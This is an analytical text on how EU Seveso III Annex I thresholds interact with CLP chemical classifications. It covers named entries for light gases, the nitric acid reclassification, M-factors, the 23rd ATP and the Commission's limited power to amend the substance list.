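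Parliament and the Council kept the numbers in the Commission's proposal but added the word "net" to the table, which excludes the weight of the cans. If cans made up a fifth of the total weight, a warehouse could hold about 188 tonnes of stock before reaching 150 tonnes net. An operator who wants to use the 5,000/50,000 thresholds must have documents showing that the cans contain neither flammable gas nor a category 1 flammable liquid.

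### Light gases and the change of unit

CLP's switch from milligrams per litre to parts per million loosened the rules for light gases. A milligram of a light gas contains more molecules than a milligram of a heavy one, so the same limit in milligrams per litre corresponds to a higher figure in ppm.

Suppose a gas has a molecular weight of 17 and a lethal concentration (LC50) of 2,600 ppm. At 25°C, this converts to:

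2,600 × 17 / 24,450 ≈ 1.8 mg/l

The old limit for "toxic" was 2 mg/l, so the gas was toxic and its thresholds were 50/200 tonnes. Under CLP, category 3 ends at 2,500 ppm, so the gas is in category 4, which Annex I does not cover. A site with 100 tonnes would drop out of the lower tier, unless the gas had another hazard that Annex I covers.

Ammonia has a molecular weight of 17, and few toxic gases are as light. A gas can drop from "toxic" to category 4 in this way only if its molecular weight is below about 19.6, because above that, 2 mg/l is less than 2,500 ppm. Somewhat heavier gases have a different problem, shown in the next table, which converts the old limits into ppm.

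| Gas | Molecular weight | Old limit for "very toxic" (ppm) | Old limit for "toxic" (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | 17 | 719 | 2,876 |
| Hydrogen sulphide | 34 | 360 | 1,438 |
| Boron trifluoride | 68 | 180 | 719 |

The upper limit for CLP category 1 is a lethal concentration of 100 ppm for every gas. A gas as heavy as hydrogen sulphide with a lethal concentration of 300 ppm was very toxic under the old system but is in category 2 under CLP. Its lower-tier threshold rises from 5 to 50 tonnes, and its upper-tier threshold from 20 to 200 tonnes. On toxicity alone, a site with 30 tonnes would go from the upper tier to not being covered by the law.

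For other gases, the change of unit extends coverage. The old system classed a gas with a molecular weight of 48 and a lethal concentration of 2,000 ppm (about 3.9 mg/l) as merely harmful. CLP puts it in category 3, so it now counts under entry H2.

Wilday and colleagues attribute the warning about light gases to two 2008 studies by Trainor and colleagues. The European Commission then gave ammonia, hydrogen sulphide and boron trifluoride their own entries in its 2010 proposal, expressly to keep their thresholds unchanged. The adopted thresholds for ammonia are 50/200 tonnes, the old figures for "toxic" substances. Those for hydrogen sulphide and boron trifluoride are 5/20 tonnes each, the old figures for "very toxic" substances.

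### The five substances from the UK survey

The survey listed five substances likely to bring new British sites into scope, and UK negotiators could use that list to argue for higher thresholds. Wilday and colleagues write that all five became named substances, but only three appear in the Annex I that the European Parliament and Council adopted.

| Substance flagged by the UK study | Adopted thresholds (tonnes) |
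|---|---|
| Methyl acrylate | 500/2,000 |
| Tert-butyl acrylate | 200/500 |
| Dazomet | 100/200 |
| Diisopropylamine | No entry |
| Dipropylamine | No entry |

Annex I lists propylamine, at 500/2,000 tonnes, but that is a different chemical from the two amines in the table. Each of those two falls under the hazard categories that its CLP classification assigns.

The relief varies among the three that did receive entries. A site with 300 tonnes of methyl acrylate would have been in the upper tier under entry H2, but is outside the law under the named entry. Dazomet's entry doubles the lower-tier threshold of H2 but keeps the upper-tier threshold at 200 tonnes. When a substance counts as a high-risk flammable liquid, for example because an operator keeps it above its boiling point, a note replaces the relief with the lower thresholds for such liquids.

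None of these entries was in the Commission's proposal. The negotiators added four more of the same kind, including propylamine, all at 500/2,000 tonnes. They also added three amines, including piperidine, at 50/200 tonnes, the old thresholds for "toxic". These thresholds are consistent with a request from the European Parliament committee that certain substances keep their Seveso II quantities after the move to CLP.

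### The case for and against such entries

The European Parliament and Council wanted to align Annex I with CLP while maintaining or increasing the existing level of protection. The entries for light gases served that aim well. Changing the unit from milligrams per litre to parts per million did not make hydrogen sulphide any less dangerous, so there was no safety reason to loosen its thresholds. The entries also kept duties in place for operators who might otherwise have been exempt.

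Bleach is harder to judge. The committee reasonably pointed out that the concentration limit had changed while the product had not, but this does not show that the old 25% exemption was right. The estimate of 200 sites also came from the industry that would have borne most of the cost. The European Commission considered whether the extra protection would justify the expense, but it discussed the protection only in general terms while estimating the expense in euros.

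The entry for heavy fuel oil is harder to defend on safety grounds. Wilday and colleagues note that testing had shown some of these oils to be toxic to the environment. The Commission chose the petroleum thresholds because they would bring in almost no new sites, a reason that doesn't address the harm a spill would do. A riverside plant can hold 2,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil without being covered, while 500 tonnes of another liquid in the same aquatic category puts a site in the upper tier. In the Commission's favour, the other petroleum products already had the higher thresholds, and a separate rule for one fuel would have needed its own justification.

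Such entries mainly favour one product over another. Under the Commission's draft, heavy fuel oil would have had a lower-tier threshold of 2,500 tonnes, while a substitute with the same aquatic hazard could have faced one of 200. The clause on alternative fuels removed heavy fuel oil's advantage over fuels with similar properties. The entries also spare existing sites the cost of coming under the law, but a company that opens a new depot gets the same thresholds.

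Negotiators did not grant everything businesses wanted, even when the argument was plausible. The European Parliament committee asked for thresholds of 1,000/5,000 tonnes for essential oils, which producers store in 180-kilogram drums. It said that many small firms would otherwise come under Seveso without presenting any new risk of a major accident, much the same case as it made for bleach. The adopted list includes neither this entry nor the committee's proposed exemption for small packages. The aerosol industry was also unsuccessful.

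The objection that entries freeze old judgements about hazard is stronger. Once a substance has a named entry, its thresholds no longer change automatically with its CLP classification. If new tests moved methyl acrylate into acute toxicity category 1, the 5/20-tonne thresholds of entry H1 would not apply. A site with 400 tonnes would still not be covered by Seveso III, unless the flammable-liquid exception applied.

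An older threshold can also be stricter than the one for the general category. Hydrogen has a named entry at 5/50 tonnes, while flammable gases in general have 10/50. Industry worried that the entry would hold back hydrogen's use as an energy carrier. The European Commission found only seven EU installations that used it this way and exceeded the threshold, and preferred to keep the threshold unchanged. It cited hydrogen's long accident history and the possibility of a future network of filling stations.

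Legislators can make thresholds less fixed by attaching conditions. Bleach loses its special thresholds if it is given any other hazard classification that Annex I covers, and the aerosol thresholds belong to a category, so they remain tied to classification. The entries for heavy fuel oil and the three light gases have no such conditions, so their thresholds stay the same regardless of later test results unless Parliament and the Council amend the list.

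## Nitric acid and later reclassifications: how sites enter Seveso without a change in Seveso

For any substance without its own entry in Annex I, a new CLP classification carries over into Seveso automatically. The experts who assess the substance do not consider what the change will mean for sites.

### From a test result to a new threshold

The process usually starts with new data, which companies often produce because REACH requires it. A national authority or a company then proposes a harmonised classification to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). ECHA publishes the proposal for comment, and its Committee for Risk Assessment gives an opinion. The Commission then decides whether to add the classification to CLP, which it does by adopting an ATP. The new classification becomes compulsory after suppliers have had time to relabel their products, about a year and a half in recent ATPs.

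Once a substance is reclassified, Seveso requires no further decision. The note on mixtures in Annex I refers to CLP "or its latest adaptation to technical progress", as quoted in *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018) by the Seveso Expert Group, which advises the Commission on how to apply the directive. The operator repeats the threshold calculation with the new category.

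Many substances have no harmonised classification. The Seveso Expert Group says that the manufacturer's or importer's own classification then applies, such as the one in the safety data sheet. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)748* (2022), a copy of the Commission's case for revising CLP, mentions a high number of wrong, outdated and conflicting classifications in ECHA's inventory. Two warehouses storing the same chemical from different suppliers could therefore fall into different tiers.

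Nitric acid went through the process twice.

| Step | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| New data | Two rat studies with highly concentrated acid | A rat study with 70% acid, 2015 |
| Proposal to ECHA | Germany, 2012 | Germany, March 2017 |
| Committee's opinion | May 2013 | June 2018 |
| ATP | 7th, July 2015, without acute toxicity | 15th, May 2020 |
| Acute toxicity classification applies | Never | 1 March 2022 |

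### The 2013 opinion on nitric acid

About three-quarters of nitric acid goes into ammonium nitrate fertiliser. Other users include steel finishers, electronics factories and dairies, which clean their pipework with it. Until the new classification, CLP listed the acid as corrosive, a hazard Annex I does not cover. At strengths of 65% or more, CLP also listed it as an oxidising liquid, which Annex I covers with thresholds of 50/200 tonnes.

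In 2013 ECHA's committee agreed with Germany that nitric acid also belonged in acute toxicity category 1 by inhalation. In the two rat studies, the LC50 was 0.2 mg/l. CLP normally works out the toxicity of a weaker solution by calculation:

100 / ATE of the mixture = C / ATE of the ingredient

ATE is the acute toxicity estimate, usually the LC50, and C is the ingredient's percentage in the mixture. A 40% solution of an acid with an ATE of 0.2 mg/l has an ATE of 0.5 mg/l, which is the upper limit of category 1 for vapours. The next table uses the same calculation and matches the one Wilday and colleagues drew up for HSE.

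| Strength of the acid | Acute toxicity category | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or more | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 10% to 40% | 2 | 50 | 200 |
| 2% to 10% | 3 | 50 | 200 |
| 1% to 2% | 4 | Not covered | Not covered |

Seveso counts the whole weight of a solution, including the water. A tank with 20 tonnes of 40% acid contains only 8 tonnes of nitric acid, but it would have put a site in the upper tier.

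Trade associations and chemical companies told HSE that 40 to 80 UK sites could come under the law for the first time. Most would be in the lower tier, and around 10% would go straight into the upper tier. About 20 existing sites would move up from the lower tier. HSE forecast only 5 to 17 new sites in Great Britain from the whole switch to Seveso III, so this one reclassification could have brought in several times as many.

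Wilday and colleagues doubted that Seveso should cover weaker nitric acid. At 20°C, white fuming nitric acid (about 98% pure) has a vapour pressure of 8,300 pascals. In 68% acid, the nitric acid contributes only 390 pascals, so a still pool should not produce a large toxic cloud. A large leak of concentrated acid could still endanger people nearby, because the acid reacts with water and with the surfaces it lands on, giving off heat and nitrogen oxides. They thought a major accident was less likely with the 15% to 40% acid used in cleaning fluids and metal treatment. They suggested that acid of 67% and below might not warrant the new status, but wanted a search of accident records and vapour data first. They also proposed it as a test case for Article 4, a procedure for removing substances from Seveso.

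### The second opinion

Manufacturers objected to the calculation for weaker acid. When nitric acid and water boil, the proportions in the vapour differ from those in the liquid, except at a strength of about 68%. The amount of acid in the vapour falls much faster than the strength of the solution, so a formula that assumes a linear relationship overstates the danger of weak acid. According to a recital in the 7th ATP, new data had cast doubt on the acute toxicity classification, so the Commission left it out until the committee had reviewed the data.

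ECHA's *Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling at EU level of nitric acid* (2018) describes the new evidence, a BASF study in which ten rats breathed vapour from 70% acid for four hours at a single concentration, 2.65 mg/l. One died nine days later, and the others had breathing problems and other severe symptoms. The LC50 was therefore above 2.65 mg/l, but the study did not show by how much. The committee judged that the LC50 was between 2 and 10 mg/l, which is category 3 for vapours. If it had put the figure above 10 mg/l, the acid would have been in category 4, which is outside Annex I.

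One national authority criticised the study for using only one dose and for keeping suffering animals alive. Test guidelines require laboratories to kill animals in severe, lasting distress and count them as deaths. The study report recorded "loss of nose tip" in four rats, but the study director replied that they had only shed a scab 2 to 3 mm wide. Even if those four counted as deaths, the LC50 would be close to 2.65 mg/l, so the dispute did not affect the category.

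The committee split nitric acid into two entries. Acid above 70% went into category 1, and acid of 70% or less went into category 3 with an ATE of 2.65 mg/l. For weaker solutions it kept the straight-line formula, which puts the lower limit of category 3 at 26.5%:

26.5 / 2.65 = 100 / 10

Austria had suggested basing the limits on vapour pressure instead. Its calculation, in ECHA's *Response to comments document (RCOM)* (2018), used the ideal gas law to find the most nitric acid that air can hold above a solution:

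vapour (mg/l) = pressure (Pa) × 63 / (8.314 × 298)

This gives about 3 mg/l for 60% acid, which has a vapour pressure of 120 pascals, and 0.76 mg/l for 50% acid, at 30 pascals. Austria concluded that 50% acid belonged in category 4. One industry commenter went further and wanted no classification below about 53% to 55%. On either view, a site with 60 tonnes of 50% acid would have stayed outside Seveso.

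The committee refused because weaker acid had hurt people. One person had died after inhaling 34% acid, and others had fallen ill after inhaling 20% to 30% acid. Spraying can also create a mist, whatever the vapour pressure. These are good reasons to warn users on the label, but they are weaker evidence about major accidents, since a person standing over a tank can inhale a dose that would never reach the neighbours.

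The European dairy industry said that more than 30 dairy plants could store over 50 tonnes of nitric acid at strengths between 26% and 65%, and that the extra Seveso duties would be heavy and expensive. The committee answered that classification concerns only a substance's intrinsic properties, not risk or socio-economic impact. Germany acknowledged that measures triggered by classification alone could look disproportionate, but said the solution had to come from the laws that use the classification. But when those laws adopt new classifications automatically, there is no separate decision in which the dairies could make their case.

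### What the final classification did to the UK estimate

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1182*, the 15th ATP, adopted both the split and the ATE. The table compares invented sites that hold nitric acid and nothing else that counts toward the Seveso thresholds.

| Stock | Before any change | Under the 2013 opinion | Since March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tonnes at 98% | Outside | Lower tier | Lower tier |
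| 60 tonnes at 98% | Lower tier | Upper tier | Upper tier |
| 60 tonnes at 68% | Lower tier | Upper tier | Lower tier |
| 10 tonnes at 60% | Outside | Lower tier | Outside |
| 60 tonnes at 60% | Outside | Upper tier | Lower tier |
| 60 tonnes at 20% | Outside | Lower tier | Outside |

The estimate of 40 to 80 new UK sites is therefore based on a classification that never took effect, and the real number was probably much smaller. Most of those sites would have entered the lower tier, mainly with 5 to 20 tonnes of acid at 40% or more, or with 50 to 200 tonnes of weaker acid. Under the final rules, the first group enters only if its acid is above 70%, and the second only if its acid is at least 26.5%. Commercial nitric acid is usually 56% to 68%, according to the Dutch public health institute RIVM (2023), so most of the first group drops out. Most of the 20 sites that were to move to the upper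 tier would stay in the lower tier unless they hold at least 200 tonnes or use stronger acid.

A dairy plant with more than 50 tonnes of nitric acid at the usual delivery strength of about 53% is now in the lower tier. It could avoid this by buying weaker acid. Sixty tonnes at 50% puts a plant in the lower tier, but the same acid diluted to 25% weighs 120 tonnes and does not count. The industry warned that buying weaker acid would mean more tanker deliveries and more transfers between tanks, which is when people are most likely to come into contact with the acid. It estimated that the risk would rise perhaps threefold. That looks high, because halving the strength only doubles the volume, but the industry is right that the risk would rise.

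### M-factors

Pollution rules can bring in a product that is almost entirely harmless. Annex I covers aquatic acute category 1 and chronic category 1 at 100/200 tonnes, and chronic category 2 at 200/500 tonnes. CLP puts a mixture in acute category 1 when ingredients in that category make up at least 25% of it. Some ingredients are far more poisonous than the category requires, so CLP multiplies their percentages by an M-factor before adding them up:

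M₁C₁ + M₂C₂ + … ≥ 25%

| LC50 in water (mg/l) | M-factor |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 |

Two extracts of pyrethrum, a natural insecticide made from flowers, have an acute M-factor of 1,000 under the 23rd ATP. An insecticide containing 0.025% of either extract reaches the 25% limit, since 1,000 × 0.025% is 25%. A warehouse with 100 tonnes of this product holds 25 kilograms of extract and is in the lower tier. If the M-factor were 1, the same 100 tonnes would have to contain 25 tonnes of extract to reach the limit.

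The chronic categories work in a similar way. According to the Seveso Expert Group, a mixture falls in chronic category 2 if it contains at least 2.5% of an ingredient in chronic category 1. An M-factor of 10 lowers that threshold to 0.25%.

CLP introduced M-factors, and the bleach case had already shown that a change in the rules for mixtures can affect hundreds of sites. M-factors also make reclassifications harder to follow. A new M-factor may bring dozens of products that contain a substance under Seveso without changing the thresholds for the pure substance, so operators have to check the composition of each product.

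### The 23rd ATP

France's industrial safety institute, Ineris, has reviewed the effect of each ATP on Seveso since 2013. Its latest review, *Modifications introduites par l'ATP 23 du CLP concernant la classification des substances* (Duffort, 2026), covers the 23rd ATP, which was published in June 2025 and applies from 1 February 2027. This ATP adds 22 entries to the list of harmonised classifications and revises 10.

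Five of the ten revisions change the thresholds for the substance itself.

| Substance | Use | Old thresholds (tonnes) | New thresholds (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isophorone diisocyanate | Plastics and coatings | 50/200 | 5/20 |
| 1,1-dichloroethylene | Making polymers | 10/50 | 5/20 |
| Folpet | Fungicide | 100/200 | 50/200 |
| Clopyralid | Herbicide | None | 100/200 |
| Tetraphosphorus trisulphide | Not given | 100/200 | None |

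Isophorone diisocyanate is likely to matter most, since companies make or import between 10,000 and 100,000 tonnes of it a year in Europe. It moves from acute toxicity category 3 to category 1. A paint factory with 30 tonnes of it and no other dangerous substances is not covered by Seveso until the end of January 2027, but is in the upper tier from 1 February. For 1,1-dichloroethylene, sites with 5 to 10 tonnes come under Seveso, and sites with 20 to 50 tonnes move from the lower to the upper tier.

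The fungicide captan keeps its thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes but gains a chronic aquatic classification with an M-factor of 10. A product with 1% captan was previously below the limit for the acute aquatic category but now falls in chronic category 2, so a warehouse with 200 tonnes of it enters the lower tier. Duffort warns operators to recheck mixtures containing captan or either of two other pesticides or biocides whose own thresholds also stay the same.

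Eight of the 22 new entries are in a category that Annex I covers. Ozone has the lowest thresholds, at 5/20 tonnes, but users generally make it on site, so few are likely to have five tonnes at once. The two pyrethrum extracts and two preservatives have thresholds of 50/200 tonnes, and the pesticides dinotefuran and bixlozone have thresholds of 100/200. The eighth, an ingredient of adhesives and coatings, was already on the list as part of a group, so its coverage is not really new.

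Seven of the eight are pesticides or biocides, or are used as such. CLP gives these products priority for harmonised classification, along with hazards such as cancer and damage to fertility, most of which Seveso's Annex I leaves out. Farm-supply warehouses are therefore more exposed to being brought under Seveso by a reclassification than one would expect from their accident record.

Duffort counts substances, and the number of affected sites could be quite different. Some suppliers may already have used the stricter categories, in which case the ATP changes nothing for their customers. The analysis covers only harmonised classifications, so operators still have to rely on their safety data sheets for other hazards.

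### Hazard classes that Annex I does not mention

The automatic reference to CLP updates which substances belong to the categories in Annex I, but it does not add new categories. When CLP creates a new hazard class, substances in that class count under Seveso only if they also belong to a category that Annex I already lists.

The clearest example is desensitised explosives, which are wetted or diluted to suppress their explosive properties. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/521* (2019), the 12th ATP, created a separate class for them to reflect changes in the GHS, with effect from October 2020. A draft of the annex, published by the Austrian Parliament, treats wetted, diluted or dissolved explosives as candidates for the new class.

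Annex I sets thresholds of 10 tonnes (lower tier) and 50 tonnes (upper tier) for most explosives, but it has no entry for desensitised explosives. A site with 30 tonnes of a wetted explosive could therefore drop out of the lower tier if the supplier reclassifies the material from explosive to the new desensitised class. That would leave a gap in protection, because the explosion hazard returns if the material dries out.

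Annex I partly closes the gap because its main explosives entry also covers substances that show explosive properties in a standard EU test of their response to heat, shock and friction. The 10/50 tonne thresholds therefore apply to a wetted product that reacts in the test, whatever its new label, but not to one that does not react while wet, even though it could become dangerous later.

Another possible route is note 5 to Annex I, under which operators must provisionally assign certain substances to the most similar category. The Seveso Expert Group applies it to waste and contaminated soil in storage, and allows operators to use transport classifications or practical experience where CLP's methods do not work. But the note is for substances "not covered by" CLP, and CLP covers desensitised explosives, so an authority that used the note for them would be stretching its wording. A member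 state can avoid the problem by writing stricter rules into its own law, as the group assumes some do for pipelines.

The UN has since revised the explosives class itself. Annex I refers to the older divisions, numbered 1.1 to 1.6, which come from transport rules and depend partly on packaging. The ninth edition of the GHS, from 2021, puts explosives in category 1 if they have no division or are outside the packaging in which they were assigned one, and puts the rest in category 2, which has three subcategories. Once CLP uses that scheme, someone will have to match the new categories to the 10/50 and 50/200 thresholds, much as the working group did for "toxic" and "very toxic". Until that is done, operators would have to keep using the old divisions for Seveso alongside the new labels. The divisions will still exist for transport, which should make this easier than it was for poisons.

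In April 2023 CLP gained six more classes, listed in *Assessment of impact* by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. Two are for endocrine disruptors, which interfere with hormones in people or in wildlife. The other four are for substances that persist in the environment and either build up in living things or move easily through water. According to a recital on EUR-Lex, the EU wanted a binding way to identify endocrine disruptors and to apply it across all its legislation. But Kättström, Beronius and colleagues (2025) found in *Impact of the new hazard classes in the CLP regulation on EU chemicals legislation* that, without revisions to other laws, the new classes would immediately affect only six regulations.

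Leaving the endocrine disruption classes out of Seveso matters little, because such harm usually comes from repeated exposure and the directive deals with sudden releases. The case for adding the persistence classes is stronger. Water from a warehouse fire can carry a persistent, mobile chemical into groundwater, and one accident may contaminate it for decades. Many persistent substances are already covered because they are also toxic to aquatic life, but a very persistent, very mobile substance without that toxicity has no entry, whatever quantity a site holds.

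### How long a reclassified site has

Reclassified sites are "other establishments" under Article 3, so they get time to adjust that "new establishments" do not. The table gives the deadlines for both, with the dates for a site that the 23rd ATP brings under Seveso on 1 February 2027.

| Duty | New establishment | Other establishment | Deadline under the 23rd ATP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification and prevention policy | Before the change | One year | 1 February 2028 |
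| Safety report (upper tier) | Before the change | Two years | 1 February 2029 |
| Internal emergency plan, and information for the authority's external plan (upper tier) | Before the change | Two years | 1 February 2029 |

The authority then has two years from receiving the information to draw up the external plan. For the paint factory with 30 tonnes of isophorone diisocyanate, that plan might not exist until early 2031, more than five years after the Commission published the new classification. The general duty to take all necessary measures against major accidents, however, applies from the first day.

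A dairy that already had 60 tonnes of 53% nitric acid in March 2022 would have had a year to notify the authorities, while one that had 40 tonnes and bought 20 more a month later would have had to notify them before the delivery. The difference is reasonable, because the second dairy could choose when to buy, but it makes the starting date important. Suppliers can adopt a new classification before it becomes compulsory, and the directive does not specify whether an early change on a data sheet starts the one-year period, so a cautious operator would count from the earlier date.

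The Seveso Expert Group says that the directive has no exemption for sites that exceed a threshold only briefly, even for less than six months. It suggests that a site whose stock temporarily falls below the threshold may prefer to keep complying, to avoid resubmitting its notification and safety report.

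## Who may amend the Seveso list of substances

In 2010 the European Commission expected later reclassifications, like that of nitric acid, to keep changing which substances Seveso covered. It expected some to bring in substances that could not cause a major accident and others to remove substances that could. Correcting either mistake meant amending Annex I by the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Commission proposes a change and Parliament and the Council adopt it. The Commission asked for the power to make these corrections itself, by delegated act. Parliament and the Council refused, but they kept the automatic reference to CLP, whose classifications the Commission updates.

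### The gap in Seveso II

Seveso II allowed one form of relief without an amendment. If a substance demonstrably presented no major-accident hazard, under criteria the Commission had set in 1998, a member state could reduce the information required in an upper-tier site's safety report. The site stayed in the upper tier and kept its other duties. Authorities rarely used this derogation, and it did not help lower-tier sites, which do not need a safety report.

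The law had no procedure for correcting the opposite mistake, which was to leave out a substance that could cause a major accident. The Commission expected 314 sites to fall outside the law when CLP's narrower category 1 replaced "very toxic", and some of their substances might still have been able to cause such an accident. Without a new mechanism, only full legislation could bring those substances back.

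### Five options and their costs

The European Commission compared five options, the last four of which could be combined.

| Option | What would change | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| (a) No change | Nothing; Annex I would still need full legislation | €8.8 million a year if new classifications added 5% more sites |
| (b) Wider derogation | States could also relax emergency plans and public information at upper-tier sites | Not quantified |
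| (c) Substance derogation | The EU could free a substance from some or all Seveso duties everywhere | About €300,000 a year to handle requests, before savings |
| (d) Site derogation | States could free qualifying sites from some or all duties, based on containment, quantity and location | Not quantified |
| (e) Safeguard clause | The EU could add a hazardous substance that CLP had left outside Seveso | Depends on how often it was used |

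The figure for option (a) is €8 million for industry plus €0.8 million for authorities. Five percent of roughly 10,000 establishments is 500 sites, so each new site would cost about €17,600 a year. At that rate, option (c) would pay for itself if it spared about 17 sites.

The 5% was an assumption, not a forecast, but later events made it look reasonable. The industry estimated 200 sites for bleach alone, or 2% of the EU total. British companies expected the first nitric acid opinion to bring in 40 to 80 sites, or 4% to 9% of the number then covered in the UK.

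The Commission wanted derogations for substances and sites, together with the safeguard clause, as a package. It worried that if each country could exempt its own sites, a lenient authority could give local companies an advantage over competitors elsewhere. Common EU criteria were meant to prevent this. The safeguard clause could have restored substances lost in the switch from "very toxic" to category 1, and also covered nanomaterials.

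The Commission argued for delegated acts mainly because they were faster. A substance that ought to be in Annex I could stay off the list until Parliament and the Council agreed to add it, leaving people near the sites without protection in the meantime. The Commission could act sooner, using its existing consultation procedures, at little extra administrative cost. It also argued that derogations would not reduce protection if authorities applied the criteria correctly, but this was hard for anyone else to check because the detailed criteria did not yet exist.

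### The proposal and what Parliament made of it

Article 4 of the draft directive contained all of these measures, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2010)781* (2010). The Commission would have used a delegated act to adopt the criteria for derogations by 30 June 2013, leaving almost two years to grant derogations before the new categories applied.

Parliament's environment committee considered the draft in 2011, with the Hungarian member János Áder as its lead negotiator. According to Parltrack's record of the legislative file, *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances*, the committee found it unacceptable that Annex VII, which was to hold the criteria, was empty. The committee filled the annex with the 1998 criteria and invited the Commission to propose better ones while Parliament could still vote on them.

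The committee also held that Annexes I and VII contained "fundamental elements" of the law. This argument is legal as well as political, because the EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only the non-essential parts of a law. Annex I is hard to regard as non-essential, since it determines who has to comply.

The committee also argued that elected legislators should decide whether to add a substance, because an addition could greatly extend the directive's scope and have large economic effects. It thought people would still be protected, because a member state that saw a danger could take its own measures at once and notify the Commission. Full legislation would be necessary only to extend the duty to the whole EU.

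The committee would have let the Commission keep a list of substances that received special treatment under strict conditions, for example in a particular form or packaging. It would also have let the Commission lower the thresholds of substances already in Annex I. This second power is hard to reconcile with the argument about cost, because cutting a threshold from 50 tonnes to 5 can bring as many sites under the directive as adding a substance.

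Governments also had reservations. A 2011 Council progress report listed delegated powers and derogations, especially those for individual sites, among the points that needed more discussion. The report did not give either side's arguments, so the recorded reasons are mostly Parliament's.

The final compromise passed in Parliament by 593 votes to 12, with 6 abstentions. It gave the Commission less than the committee had offered.

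| Decision | Commission's proposal, 2010 | Parliament's committee, 2011 | Adopted directive, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt a substance throughout the EU | Delegated act | Delegated act, under strict conditions | New legislation, after an assessment |
| Exempt an individual site | National authority | National authority, for some upper-tier duties only | No general power |
| Add a substance | Delegated act | New legislation | New legislation |
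| Set the criteria | Delegated act | In the directive itself | In the directive itself |

One waiver for individual sites remains. If the safety report shows that an accident would not endanger anyone outside the site, the authority can decide that no external emergency plan is needed. The site keeps its tier and its other duties. According to the European Commission, authorities had done this for about 4% of upper-tier sites by the end of 2018.

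The committee also wanted the Commission to check, within six months of every ATP, whether Annex I needed adapting. The adopted directive has no such deadline, only a recital stating that an assessment should start swiftly after a reclassification, to spare operators and authorities unnecessary burdens.

### What Article 4 requires

The Commission can start an assessment under Article 4 on its own initiative, and it must do so if a member state notifies it that a substance presents no major-accident hazard. The state must justify the notification with data on the substance's properties and the conditions in which companies store and use it. A company or trade association has no right to demand an assessment, so it has to persuade a national authority or the Commission to act.

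The test is strict. Under the text that the European Parliament and Council adopted, it must be "impossible in practice" for the substance to cause a release that could create a major accident. This must hold in normal conditions and in any abnormal ones that someone could reasonably foresee, such as a fire. The assessment must rest on at least one of three characteristics:

- the physical form of the substance, in normal handling or after a leak
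- its inherent properties, especially those that affect how it spreads, such as molecular mass and vapour pressure
- for mixtures, the maximum concentration of the substances in them.

The assessment should also consider containment and ordinary packaging where appropriate, particularly if other EU laws regulate them. That wording suits aerosol cans, which the Commission had named as a candidate for a later exemption. But a fire in an aerosol warehouse is easy to foresee, and the industry would have to show that such a fire could not become a major accident.

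Weak nitric acid, the test case that Wilday and colleagues suggested, illustrates the difficulty. Article 4 admits evidence such as the acid's low vapour pressure, which ECHA's committee had not accepted as a basis for classification. But a spill onto metal is foreseeable and could still release toxic fumes. Wilday and colleagues judged a major accident with weak acid only "less likely", whereas the test requires it to be impossible.

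If a substance passes, the Commission "shall, if appropriate" propose legislation to exclude it. The article sets no deadline, and the exclusion takes effect only if Parliament and the Council adopt it. Member states may still keep stricter rules for the substance.

Article 4 also provides only for excluding a substance, not for raising its threshold. A dairy with 60 tonnes of 53% nitric acid might have a good case for a threshold of 500 tonnes but a poor case for removing the threshold altogether. The Commission could propose a higher threshold under its ordinary right to propose laws, but a notification under Article 4 would not oblige it to consider one.

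The article also does not help when a substance is missing from Annex I, because it applies only to dangerous substances, which the European Parliament and Council define as those that Annex I covers. The proposed safeguard clause would have filled this gap.

### The powers the Commission did receive

Article 25 lets the Commission adapt Annexes II to VI to technical progress by delegated act. These annexes list what operators must include in safety reports, prevention policies and emergency plans, what information must be available to the public, and which accidents a state must report. The European Parliament and Council added that such changes must not substantially alter the obligations of states or operators. The Commission could therefore add an item to the required contents of a safety report but could not require another site to write one.

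Under Article 26, the power runs for five years from 13 August 2012 and renews automatically for further five-year periods unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also block an individual act within two months of receiving it, or four if they extend the period.

The European Commission did not use this power in the first nine years. In its first report on the delegation, it explained that the directive had applied in full only since June 2015. The second, the *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and to the Council* of August 2021, found no evident technical progress that called for a change. The Commission hardly needed the power that legislators had considered safe to delegate, while chemical classifications, which determine the scope of Annex I, kept changing.

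### The record of Article 4

The Seveso Expert Group met on 1 February 2013 to discuss the method the Commission intended to develop for using Article 4, according to EU Monitor's *Seveso expert group*. The consultancy AMEC then worked on a method with Ineris and EU-VRi. The study was ready in December 2014, six months before Seveso III applied. AMEC's *Final report Annex 3* and *Final report Annex 5* (both 2014) cover, respectively, how to assess the environmental consequences of an accident and guidance on additional elements of an assessment.

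There is no sign that an assessment has ever led to the removal of a substance. The directive requires the Commission to take the implementation of Article 4 into account when it reports every four years on how Seveso is working. Neither the Commission's 2021 report nor its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers 2019 to 2022, mentions the article. A removal would be hard to overlook, because it would have required a new law amending the directive. These reports could have omitted an assessment that ended in a refusal, or an informal request that went no further.

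A wider review of the directive's scope has also been delayed. Parliament and the Council asked the European Commission to include in its first four-yearly report, due by 30 September 2020, an assessment of whether the scope needed amending. The Commission published that report a year late and postponed the assessment to 2023, when it expected to have more data. Its 2025 report contains no such assessment either. That report describes battery and hydrogen safety as critical concerns, especially in warehouses, but the Commission's response is to share knowledge and good practice among authorities.

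Article 4's strict test probably explains much of the lack of results. A government would have to prove that an accident was impossible and then wait for a full legislative procedure, perhaps to benefit a few dozen sites. Seveso III took just over 18 months from proposal to adoption. Pressure for exemptions had also eased for two reasons. Negotiators had already given bleach, heavy fuel oil and several other products their own entries in Annex I, and the final classification of nitric acid was much milder than the one in the first opinion.

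### How the Commission changes coverage through CLP

The Commission cannot amend Annex I, but it can change which substances fall under the annex's categories by adopting an ATP under CLP. This does not require Parliament and the Council to amend Seveso.

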